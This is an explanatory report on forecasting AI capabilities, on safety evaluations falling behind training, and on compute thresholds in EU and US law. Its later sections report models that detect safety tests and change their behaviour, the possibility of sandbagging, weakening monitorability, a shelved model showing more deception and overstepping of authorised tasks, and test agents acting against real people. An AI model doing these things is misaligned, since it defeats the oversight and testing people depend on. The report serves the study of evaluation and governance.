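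Even then, the forecast will be rough. If a developer estimates 95 percent success per step, give or take 2 points, the chance of completing a ten-step task could be anywhere from 48 to 74 percent. Averaging over the steps can also mislead. A model that succeeds 99 percent of the time on nine steps and 10 percent of the time on the tenth has a 9 percent chance of finishing, but its average of about 90 percent would suggest a 35 percent chance. A model that detects and corrects its own mistakes will do better than the formula predicts.

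Some sudden jumps in performance are not caused by how a task is scored. In later experiments, models performed no better than chance on certain tasks until their pretraining loss fell below a particular level, even when scored with a continuous metric. A developer whose model has not reached that level has no early progress to extrapolate from.

### Models with equal loss and unequal ability

Reinforcement learning makes the link between loss and scores looser still. Kaplan's article compares models on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index. These are the clearest cases, with losses and scores as 机器之心 reports them:

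| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The losses can be compared only within each company. The scores can be compared between the two companies, but only roughly, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one.

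Anthropic's three Sonnet models appeared over eight months and gained 10.5 points, or about 16 points a year, with no visible change in loss. OpenAI's models gained 22 points between GPT-4o and o3, while loss fell by 0.002. Epoch AI's own index gives o3 a similar score of 147, so the result does not depend on Anthropic's scoring method.

GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points less. It scored 10 points more than GPT-4o, which, like GPT-4.5, was not a reasoning model. So among models with similar post-training, the one with the lower loss was better. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's summary that loss tends to put a lower bound on capability but no upper bound.

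Anthropic's models since June 2026 fit this reading well. They range from Fable 5, with a loss of 0.250 and a score of 169.9, to an unreleased November model with a loss of 0.225 and a score of 186.3. Among the seven with published figures for both, the model with the lower loss has the higher score in every neighboring pair but one. In that pair, an unreleased August model had a slightly lower loss than Opus 5.5 but scored 1.6 points lower. Loss seems to rank one company's models correctly over a few months, when its post-training changes little, but not when the company adopts a new kind of post-training.

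In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov (2026) estimated how much of recent progress happens without any change in loss. He measured the loss of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, corrected for differences between tokenizers, and fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's ECI score from this loss and the release date. At the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95 percent interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of their progress (52 percent, interval 35 to 75 percent) would have happened even if base models had stopped improving.

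The formula accounts for 90 percent of the variation in scores, which is better than the Sonnet and o3 comparisons might suggest. Including the date helps a lot because it is a proxy for the state of post-training at the time. But Ivanov fitted the formula to existing models, all of them reasoning models, so it would not have predicted the arrival of reasoning models. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A forecaster in early 2024 who knew the future loss of every base model would still have greatly underestimated how fast scores would rise.

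### Pachocki's case for loss

Pachocki gives loss a much larger role. He thinks new and surprising capabilities come mainly from progress on compression. He notes that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing, does not lower the model's perplexity. If he is right about compression, longer reasoning cannot replace better pretraining.

Pachocki's evidence pairs loss levels with the models and capabilities that appeared at them. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists GPT-3.5 at about 0.99, GPT-4 at about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki extends the pattern and expects more "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. He also has practical reasons to watch loss. Ordinary benchmarks stop being informative once models get nearly everything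 right, while loss can keep falling. Developers can also measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, and it may give warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test.

OpenAI is already close to that range, since its unreleased November model had a loss of 0.732. If the recent acceleration lasts and loss keeps falling at the 2026 rate of 0.156 a year, OpenAI would reach 0.70 about two and a half months after that model, around February 2027. At its average rate since 2022, about 0.043 a year, it would take about nine months, until around August 2027.

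It is much less clear what will happen when a model reaches that range. The range comes from extrapolating a few past cases in which people matched abilities to losses after the fact. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. A forecast of unspecified "transformative capabilities" is also hard to prove wrong because new models often do something impressive.

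Pachocki acknowledges some of these limits. According to Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, he names four problems with using loss as a shared measure, including that it is far removed from evaluations anyone could act on and that its floor, E in the Chinchilla formula, is unknown. The same drop in loss can represent very different amounts of progress depending on that floor. If the floor for OpenAI's test text is 0.50, going from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 23 percent of the loss above it. If the floor is 0.65, the same step removes 55 percent. Assuming the Chinchilla exponent applies, the step would take about 4 times the effective compute in the first case and about 80 times in the second.

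Reasoning models are the hardest case for Pachocki's view, because the gains from GPT-4o to o3 were as large as many gains from pretraining but came with almost no change in loss. He would presumably reply that reinforcement learning drew out abilities that pretraining had already created. The chess experiments by Shen and colleagues only partly support this, since reinforcement learning also brought out correct moves that the model had almost never made before. For someone worried about dangerous capabilities, the distinction matters little, because an ability hidden in the base model becomes dangerous when someone finds a way to use it.

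Larsen and colleagues, who forecast AI development at the AI Futures Project, think today's base models could plausibly become superhuman AI researchers through post-training alone. If so, a standard example of a dangerous capability could emerge without any further fall in loss. Pachocki is probably right that lower loss makes new abilities more likely, but a steady loss isn't evidence that new abilities won't appear.

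### From benchmark scores to harm

Some forecasters skip loss and predict scores on the benchmarks closest to dangerous abilities. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) did this for SWE-Bench (software repair), Cybench (hacking challenges) and RE-Bench (AI research engineering). The paper first used a model's release date to predict its ranking on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, and then used that ranking to predict its benchmark scores.

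They made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation, meaning how much effort someone puts into finding the prompts, tools and surrounding software that bring out a model's best performance. For SWE-Bench Verified at the start of 2026, they predicted 54 percent with low elicitation and 87 percent with high elicitation. Anthropic reported about 81 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the high-elicitation forecast overshot by only about 6 points. The two forecasts were 33 points apart, which means elicitation can matter far more than the error in the trend.

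Benchmark scores are good for ranking models, but a model with twice the score is not necessarily twice as dangerous, so even a correct forecast of a score can be hard to interpret. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) observed that the real-world meaning of benchmark performance remained unclear despite rapid progress. They proposed METR's time horizon, which is expressed in hours of human work, as a more meaningful measure. Hours are easier to interpret than a percentage, but the same time horizon can matter more in some fields than in others. A model that completes day-long tasks half the time might be very useful to a programmer, who can check the work and try again, and much less useful to someone handling a pathogen, for whom a failed attempt can be fatal.

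Threat simulations come closer to measuring harm. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a test in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack. Only some of them have access to the model, and the testers measure how much the model raises the success rate, which is often called uplift.

Such a trial needs many participants to measure uplift precisely. Suppose 5 of 100 novices succeed without the model and 15 of 100 succeed with it. The measured uplift is 10 percentage points, but the 95 percent interval runs from about 2 to 18, so the model might make almost no difference or might more than quadruple the success rate. The result also depends on which tools the comparison group may use. If that group has an older model, the trial measures only what the new one adds, and small increases across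 successive models could add up to a large one.

Using uplift to estimate expected harm requires facts that no test of the model can provide, such as how many people would attempt an attack, whether they could get the materials, and how well defenders would respond. These can change while the model stays the same.

### What a developer can know before a run ends

Before training starts, a developer knows the planned compute and can predict the loss closely from small runs that use the same methods. It can also reasonably guess the base model's average score. During the run, it can compare the loss with the prediction, allowing for the extra drop in loss when the learning rate falls near the end. A loss well below the prediction is a good reason to test earlier.

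The developer can also test copies of the model saved partway through training. For the test to be useful, each copy needs some quick post-training first. The test should score individual steps as well as complete tasks, because a model that fails nearly every complete task may already succeed at most of the steps. This can reveal a dangerous ability early, but a reassuring result applies only to that copy with that post-training.

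Only tests of the finished model can show which abilities it has after reinforcement learning, and how much tools and longer reasoning improve them. To find out whether the model helps a novice do something harmful, a developer needs to run a trial with people. Loss and compute can help a developer decide when to run these tests, but neither predicts abilities well enough to justify skipping them.

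## How safety evaluation can fall behind training

While testers evaluate a model, developers keep training new models and improving existing ones, so a test result can be out of date or wrong by the time anyone acts on it.

### Building and running the tests

To measure time horizons, METR has to time skilled people on its tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the original tasks took people 8 hours or less, so METR had to build longer ones as models improved. In January, METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number taking at least 8 hours from 14 to 31.

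Long tasks take a lot of expert time to prepare. If three people attempt each of those 31 tasks, they will need at least 744 hours in total. If every task took a 40-hour week, they would need 3,720 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work for one person. Changing the test also means measuring old models again. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some were no longer available. METR warns on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its limited capacity may lead it to measure a new model late or skip it.

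Testing can itself be dangerous. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, reported that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had acted against real people. The institute had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. According to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it paused its riskiest cyber evaluations while it restricted internet access, set up live monitoring and reconsidered the tests' design. It could not resume most of its evaluation work until around October 1.

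### Tests that become too easy

A test gives little information about the abilities of a model that passes nearly all of it. In March 2026, METR (2026) noted that none of its roughly 230 tasks took people more than 30 hours. Its estimates of time horizons were often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, so a model with an estimated horizon of 20 hours might have a true horizon anywhere from 10 to 40 hours.

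By November, that collection of tasks could no longer measure the best models well. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports from METR's November 20 update that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of the tasks that the best models can finish has been doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the uncertainty between 10 and 40 hours amounts to about seven months of progress, and doubling the length of the longest task keeps the test useful for only another 3.6 months.

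In their update, Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, says the researchers found none of the designs useful. They still rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", an improvement on models from a year earlier, which were "clearly below the bar". Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

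Models soon master tests that a program can grade, because reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer. Open-ended tasks should stay difficult for longer, but people have to grade them, which is slow, and the results are less certain because graders can disagree. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

Once a model masters a test, its score is only a lower bound on its ability, so the test can no longer show that the model is below a dangerous level. The developer then has to build a harder test or take precautions as if the model had the dangerous ability.

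### Abilities found after the test

An evaluation tests a model with the tools, prompts and reasoning time that the testers gave it. If someone later finds a better way to use the same model, the result may no longer apply. The gap between Apollo Research's low- and high-elicitation forecasts suggests that the difference can be large. Further post-training can have a similar effect.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks, as developers adjust the model and its surrounding software and people change how they use it. They want every audit to state the conditions under which its findings hold, and the findings to lapse when those conditions change. For example, a finding that a model cannot plan a certain attack with up to 100,000 tokens of reasoning would lapse if the developer raised the limit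 to a million. This would keep developers from unknowingly relying on an old result, though it would not make testing faster.

### Use inside the company before review ends

Public measurements usually start when a model is released. METR's November update covers only public models, although Anthropic and OpenAI had stronger unreleased models that month. Brundage and colleagues argue that audits should also cover the use of AI systems inside companies, because a model can do harm without being released.

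Outside reviews of internal models have taken a long time. On October 20, 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). That section of the August report covers the danger of models acting against their developers' intentions in important settings. The reviewers relied entirely on the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but removed nothing. A later study with much deeper access took METR researchers a few months, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026).

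In an assessment published on November 5, METR attributed much of Anthropic's faster progress to AI. Days earlier, Anthropic had told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic had already crossed that threshold. If Cotra is right, Anthropic's researchers were working with a capability above the threshold before the company concluded that it had crossed it.

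### Models that recognize tests

A model that recognizes a test may behave differently than in ordinary use. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, its newer models can often tell when they are being tested. Unrealistic data or inconsistent responses from a simulated tool can reveal the test. OpenAI therefore also monitors models during training and internal use, and uses other AI agents to search for misbehavior.

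The UK government's tests show the same problem. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that, in tests before its release, a recent model very often considered that it might be in an evaluation. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected in May.

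Anthropic has tried to measure whether recognizing a test changes what a model does. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state examines each test transcript, and a judge model scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means awareness of the test influenced a concrete choice. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 percent of transcripts scored 6 or more for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models.

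Anthropic does not report whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, and cheema rightly objects that readers therefore cannot adjust the results. If a model misbehaved in 2 percent of transcripts, and awareness prevented all misbehavior in 43 percent of them, the rate in the others would be 2/0.57, or 3.5 percent, which is a modest correction. But the true rate could be much higher if the model mostly recognized the tests in which it would otherwise have misbehaved.

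These results are mainly about how a model chooses to behave. Awareness of being tested would spoil a test of dangerous capabilities only if the model deliberately performed badly. Recognizing a test makes that possible, but the OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI findings above do not show a model hiding a dangerous ability in this way.

### Evaluation intervals in effective compute

An evaluation interval is the amount of time or effective compute that a developer allows between two rounds of testing. Three companies put figures on it in their early safety policies:

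- Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including in the middle of a training run, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools.
- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled, or after a major algorithmic breakthrough.
- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 aimed for tests after every sixfold increase and every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

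If effective compute grows by a factor of G a year, a k-fold interval lasts

12 × ln k / ln G months

If compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 12-fold. With a tenfold gain in efficiency, it grows 40-fold.

| Early policy | Interval | At 12-fold growth a year | At 40-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2× | 3.3 months | 2.3 months |
| Anthropic | 4× | 6.7 months | 4.5 months |
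| Google DeepMind | 6× | 8.7 months | 5.8 months |

These intervals assume steady growth, but a single fourfold efficiency gain covers Anthropic's whole interval at once. Suppose a developer tests a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP and then finds a method that is four times as efficient. A second model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP has four times the effective compute of the first, so a test is due. A developer counting raw FLOP would see no change and, if it waited for raw compute to quadruple, would next test a model with 16 times the effective compute of the first.

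Even without a sudden gain, counting raw FLOP makes the interval between tests too long. If raw compute grows fourfold a year, a developer that tests after each fourfold increase in raw compute tests once a year. In that time effective compute grows 12-fold or 40-fold, which amounts to 1.8 to 2.7 of Anthropic's intervals between tests.

Effective compute is harder to measure than raw compute. Anthropic's 2023 policy suggested tracking it through measures of model capability such as loss. The time-based rules were useful because loss largely misses the effects of reinforcement learning, so a rule based on loss alone would not have required a new test between GPT-4o and o3.

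### How the policies changed

When Anthropic revised its policy in October 2024, it kept the fourfold figure but lengthened the time between tests from three months to six. It said that testing every three months had forced its teams to prioritize frequent tests over more thorough ones and better methods. This shows that evaluation can lag even when a company wants to test often. In six months, effective compute grows 3.5-fold at the slower rate above and 6.3-fold at the faster one.

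In February 2025, Google DeepMind replaced its sixfold figure with regular tests of its most powerful models and tests of any model that might be exceptionally more capable than earlier ones. OpenAI dropped its twofold figure in April 2025 and instead listed the occasions for a review, such as the release of a new frontier model or a significant change in how people can use an existing one. OpenAI also said that a growing set of automated tests would help it keep up with more frequent model updates. Both revisions give the companies more discretion and make it harder for outsiders to show that a test is overdue.

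The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July 2026 has a threshold for the speed of progress. As Cotra describes it, Anthropic meets the threshold if overall capabilities improve, or it expects them to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI doing research rather than from more compute or other inputs. The threshold covers gains that a FLOP count would miss, but someone has to measure the rate of progress and work out its cause. METR took months to do this and was still uncertain.

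### How large a safety margin has to be

A developer that acts only when a model reaches a dangerous level will act too late, because the model can improve before the next test and during it. The early policies therefore called for a safety margin, meaning that tests should flag a model while it is still some way below that level. Anthropic's 2023 policy aimed for a margin of six times the effective compute, deliberately larger than its fourfold interval between tests, so that training could continue safely during an evaluation.

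The size of the margin follows from the interval and the time a review takes. In the worst case, a model narrowly passes one test. Its effective compute then grows k-fold before the next test begins, and keeps growing for the r months until someone acts on the result. The margin must therefore be at least

k × G^(r/12)

With a fourfold interval, the margin needed is:

| Time from start of test to action | At 12-fold growth a year | At 40-fold growth a year |
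|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 4.9× | 5.4× |
| 2 months | 6.1× | 7.4× |
| 3 months | 7.4× | 10.1× |

Anthropic's sixfold margin allowed about two months for a review at the slower rate and 1.3 months at the faster one. Any improvement the company fails to count shortens that time. If better prompting is equivalent to a twofold increase in effective compute and the company leaves it out, the margin has to be twice as large to compensate.

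Yearly averages also don't show how fast compute accumulates within a single training run. Suppose a new model trains at constant speed for 100 days and finishes with 16 times the effective compute of the last model tested. It matches the old model on about day 6 and reaches four times the old model's effective compute on day 25, when a test is due. On day 37 it passes the margin of six times. The developer therefore has 12 days to run the test and decide what to do before it must either pause the run or accept that the model has exceeded the margin.

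Turning a margin in effective compute into a test score is also difficult. The developer has to know how a model with one-sixth of the effective compute of a dangerous one would perform, but compute predicts individual abilities poorly. Testers can use easier versions of the dangerous task or score its steps separately, but they may still set the warning score too high.

### Previewing a successor with more inference compute

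One proposal for getting earlier warning is to give an existing model far more inference compute than it normally uses. If longer reasoning can make up for less training, the results give a preview of what the next model will do with an ordinary amount. The method works like this:

1. The developer chooses a model that has already passed its safety tests.
2. It estimates how much inference compute the successor will use on a task, and gives the existing model perhaps 100 times as much.
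3. It sets the model a dangerous design problem in a secure environment, without letting it carry out the design.
4. If the model fails, the successor will probably fail too when given the ordinary amount. If it succeeds, the developer has a warning before it trains the successor.

This is attractive because a dangerous ability would first appear in a model that people already know fairly well, and only when each answer uses a lot of compute. The total compute is still small compared with training. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. If the successor would normally write 10,000 tokens, the preview uses a million, or 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. A thousand such attempts take 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is two millionths of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run.

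Repeated sampling works best when solutions are hard to find but easy to check. If each attempt independently has a 0.1 percent chance of success, 100 attempts give a 9.5 percent chance of at least one success, and 1,000 attempts give a 63 percent chance. With the extra compute, testers can observe an ability that they would probably miss in a few attempts.

But if a model has a one-in-a-million chance of success per attempt, 1,000 attempts will produce a success only 0.1 percent of the time. Better training might still raise the successor's chance to 10 percent per attempt. No plausible amount of reasoning would let GPT-2, OpenAI's small model of 2019, solve hard competition mathematics, although later models can. Reinforcement learning can produce the same kind of change, as it did in the chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, and a preview could miss that change.

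Nobody knows how much inference compute is equivalent to a given improvement in training, and the answer probably differs between tasks. Giving a current model 100 times more inference compute might match the next model at programming but fall far short in biology, where checking an answer may require a laboratory. A new training method can also change this ratio unpredictably. Users can let the next model reason for longer too, so a test that only approximates its ordinary use understates what a determined attacker could get from it.

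The test is itself risky because it deliberately tries to draw a dangerous design out of a model. If it succeeds, the developer has useful evidence that it should strengthen its protections early. A failure is much weaker evidence and should not delay tests of the model's successor.

### Whether review can hold back training

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, and that the Wall Street Journal had described more deception and more trouble staying within authorized tasks. This shows that an internal review can stop a release, even at a company under heavy competitive pressure. But OpenAI had already trained the model, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the review seems to have delayed the public release of a stronger model by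 weeks.

Anthropic intervened earlier in the process, before pretraining began. On November 30, Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its parameters, and said that no incident had prompted the decision. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

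One skeptical commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining a model and would have spent the next weeks on post-training anyway. This is possible, since Anthropic did have an unreleased model in November. Another commenter replied that the company was also moving researchers from capabilities to safety, which a cosmetic pause would not require.

The delay will probably have little effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the AI Futures Project's model gives a median postponement of two to three days, about one twentieth of the six weeks. The project's forecasters think this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the company can start its training run in January with better methods than it had in November.

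Amodei and Lifland are measuring different things. A six-week delay can make a company lose its commercial lead even if the whole field reaches a dangerous capability only days later than it otherwise would. The delay also gives Anthropic time to prepare security and tests, although nobody can evaluate the finished model until training ends.

Anthropic's other measure applies once a model exists. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland estimates that doing this throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes a legal waiting period, initially of 60 to 90 days, but rejects a complete halt to AI development as infeasible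 and undesirable. Lifland estimates that a waiting period of that length would delay the same two milestones by about two months and by three and a half to five months, respectively.

Each day of waiting under the 14-day rule therefore has a far larger effect than a day of pretraining delay, because the rule slows the use of new models to build the next ones. It also gives evaluators a fixed period to test a model before it affects further research. Two weeks is enough for automated tests and some expert work, but not for a study like METR's, which took months. Even a 90-day wait would leave little time to repeat such a study if the first results were unclear.

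## The case for compute thresholds and the laws that use them

Safety reviews take weeks or months, so evaluators need to know which training runs to prepare for before those runs end. A compute threshold helps by attaching legal duties to every run above a set number of operations. Heim and Koessler (2024) make a detailed case for such rules. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025), a law journal article that Heim co-wrote, gives nearly the same reasons: compute tracks capability and risk, developers can calculate it before training, outsiders can check the figure, and a high threshold spares small developers.

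### Compute as a sign of capability and risk

Scaling laws connect compute to loss, and benchmark results connect loss to ability. Heim and Koessler connect ability to harm by pointing out that someone with bad intentions can do more damage with a more capable model. People also use capable models more widely and rely on them more, so failures matter more.

Heim and Koessler concede that none of the links from compute to loss, loss to ability, and ability to risk is tight, and the correlation between compute and risk is weaker still. If each link had a correlation of 0.8 and compute affected risk only through loss and ability, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8³, or about 0.51. Compute would then explain only about a quarter of the variation in risk.

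Compute is hard to fake. A developer could make a model do badly on a particular test without making it less dangerous, but using less compute with the same methods produces a weaker model. Better methods, however, let a developer reach the same capability with compute below the threshold. Heim and Koessler regard this as natural progress, not evasion, but the model is equally dangerous whatever the developer's motive.

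Compute has become a weaker predictor of ability since 2024. Heim and Koessler (2024) wrote that post-training could improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, but doubted that it would let a model overtake others pretrained with orders of magnitude more. OpenAI's o3 later outscored the unusually large GPT-4.5 by 12 points. In *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that pretraining compute now indicates capability less reliably. Heim is also an author of this study, which outside experts wrote for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. Heim and Koessler expected any such change to be gradual, whereas Erben, Negele and colleagues warn that breakthroughs in method tend to come suddenly.

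The premise holds up better when comparing models from the same period. According to Erben and colleagues, developers have generally used efficiency gains to build larger models rather than to cut compute. If that continues, most of the strongest models at any given time will come from large training runs, even though no fixed amount of compute corresponds to a fixed level of ability.

### Counting compute before training starts

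Counting compute is much easier than measuring ability. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the 6ND rule gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, about 7 percent more. Estimates from hardware and from architecture can differ by a factor of two. Training compute is growing four to five times a year, so a twofold difference equals five or six months of growth.

Deciding what to count is harder. Erben and colleagues would count computation that directly updates the final model's parameters and leave out discarded experiments, but this rule leaves some cases unclear. If a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, into one mixture-of-experts model, the total could be 10²⁵ or 10²⁶. They recommend counting only the largest component, though they admit that a developer could exploit this to hide compute.

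A developer becomes more certain of the total as training approaches. Erben and colleagues estimate the usual timetable, which varies between companies:

| Time before training | What the developer knows | Reliability of the compute estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 12 months | Rough design and the most compute it could use | Very low |
| 1 to 3 months | Architecture, approximate size and amount of data | Low |
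| 2 to 6 weeks | Results of small trial runs | Moderate |
| Days to 2 weeks | Final configuration and committed chips | High |

A reliable estimate therefore gives a regulator little notice before training starts, plus the two to six months that training usually takes. That is enough time to find testers and prepare secure computers, although the finished model can't be tested until training ends. This timetable also assumes a distinct training run. If a developer keeps updating an existing model, there is no obvious starting date, and the model's total compute may cross the threshold gradually.

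### Checking the count from outside

Most large runs take place in data centers whose operators know how many chips a customer used and for how long. An operator can estimate the compute from these figures without seeing the model's design or training data, which developers guard closely. Verifying a capability score, by contrast, may require access to the model.

Regulators could also ask a developer for separate compute estimates based on hardware and on architecture, and investigate if they differ widely. This would catch mistakes, but both figures come from the developer, so a consistent false report would pass. Erben and colleagues suggest also checking the electricity used and investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. However, the performance check could not distinguish a developer that had underreported from an honest one with better methods.

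Checking with data center operators can also miss training runs, because a developer may own its data centers or split a run between several suppliers. About 75 percent of data centers are outside Europe, so the EU would need help from other governments or a way to enforce its rules abroad. Compute is easier to verify than most alternatives, but no regulator can yet be sure of finding an undeclared run.

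### Keeping small developers out

Training costs rise with compute, so a high threshold mostly affects companies that can afford to comply. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $7 million and a run of 10²⁶ about $70 million. These figures assume cheap chip rental and leave out salaries and earlier experiments.

A fixed compute threshold exempts fewer companies every year. Heim and Koessler report that the compute a dollar buys on AI chips doubles about every 2.1 years. At that rate, the price of a 10²⁶ FLOP run falls to $7 million in about seven years. Erben and colleagues' forecasts of how many models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP at various dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007. A regulator could evaluate 25 models thoroughly, but probably not 2,000.

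### A trigger for scrutiny

A compute threshold could be used to decide which models to examine, or to decide which models are dangerous enough to restrict without further evidence. Heim and Koessler, and Pistillo and colleagues, defend only the first use, because compute is too crude a measure of danger to justify burdensome restrictions.

Suppose developers train 100 models, ten of them above the compute threshold. Two of those ten are dangerous, and so is one model below the threshold. If the threshold is a trigger for evaluation and the evaluations work, regulators examine the ten models and restrict only the two dangerous ones. If it is a measure of danger, they restrict all ten. Either way, they miss the dangerous model below the threshold. Using compute as a trigger therefore answers the objection that a threshold catches harmless models, but not the objection that it misses dangerous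 ones.

Other fields of regulation use similar thresholds. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level before assessing ecological risk more fully. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks they create. Heim and Koessler argue that a crude metric should generally trigger light, provisional duties, and that burdensome or lasting ones need a better metric. They make an exception for precautions that cannot wait for test results, such as protecting a model's parameters from theft during training.

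Compute could also matter in court, even without a formal threshold. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that a judge might treat very high training compute as evidence that a developer should have foreseen harm.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, and its duties for general-purpose AI models (those that can perform a wide range of tasks) began to apply a year later. Article 51 classifies a general-purpose model as posing "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has such capabilities. The Commission can also classify a model below that threshold, using criteria such as the quality of its training data and its number of users. This lets the EU reach a dangerous model that the threshold misses if someone notices it.

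A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold or learning that it will. The developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite reaching the threshold. Unless that argument succeeds, Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission expects developers to estimate total training compute before the main pretraining run, so notification should usually come before training. Evaluation can come later, since the Act does not require developers to pass a test before starting a run. Developers who sign the accompanying code of practice agree to assess the model's risks and send a report to the Commission's AI Office before placing the model on the EU market. Signing is voluntary, but following the code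 is the simplest way to show compliance.

The guidelines also cover companies that modify someone else's model. As a rough test, a company becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For an original trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that means more than 10²⁵ FLOP of additional training.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models itself and restrict their sale in the EU. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

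### The revoked federal order

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set the US threshold at 10²⁶ training operations, more than any known model had used at the time. Companies had to tell the government about current and planned development of models above the threshold. They also had to report how they protected the models' parameters and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. The order did not require companies to do this testing, but Heim and Koessler thought having to report the results would push them to do it.

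A separate threshold of 10²³ operations applied to models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a training run of that size costs only about $70,000, so this threshold would not have exempted small developers. Heim and Koessler were also unsure that compute predicts risk well in biology, where the quality of the data matters more.

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

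### California, New York and Illinois

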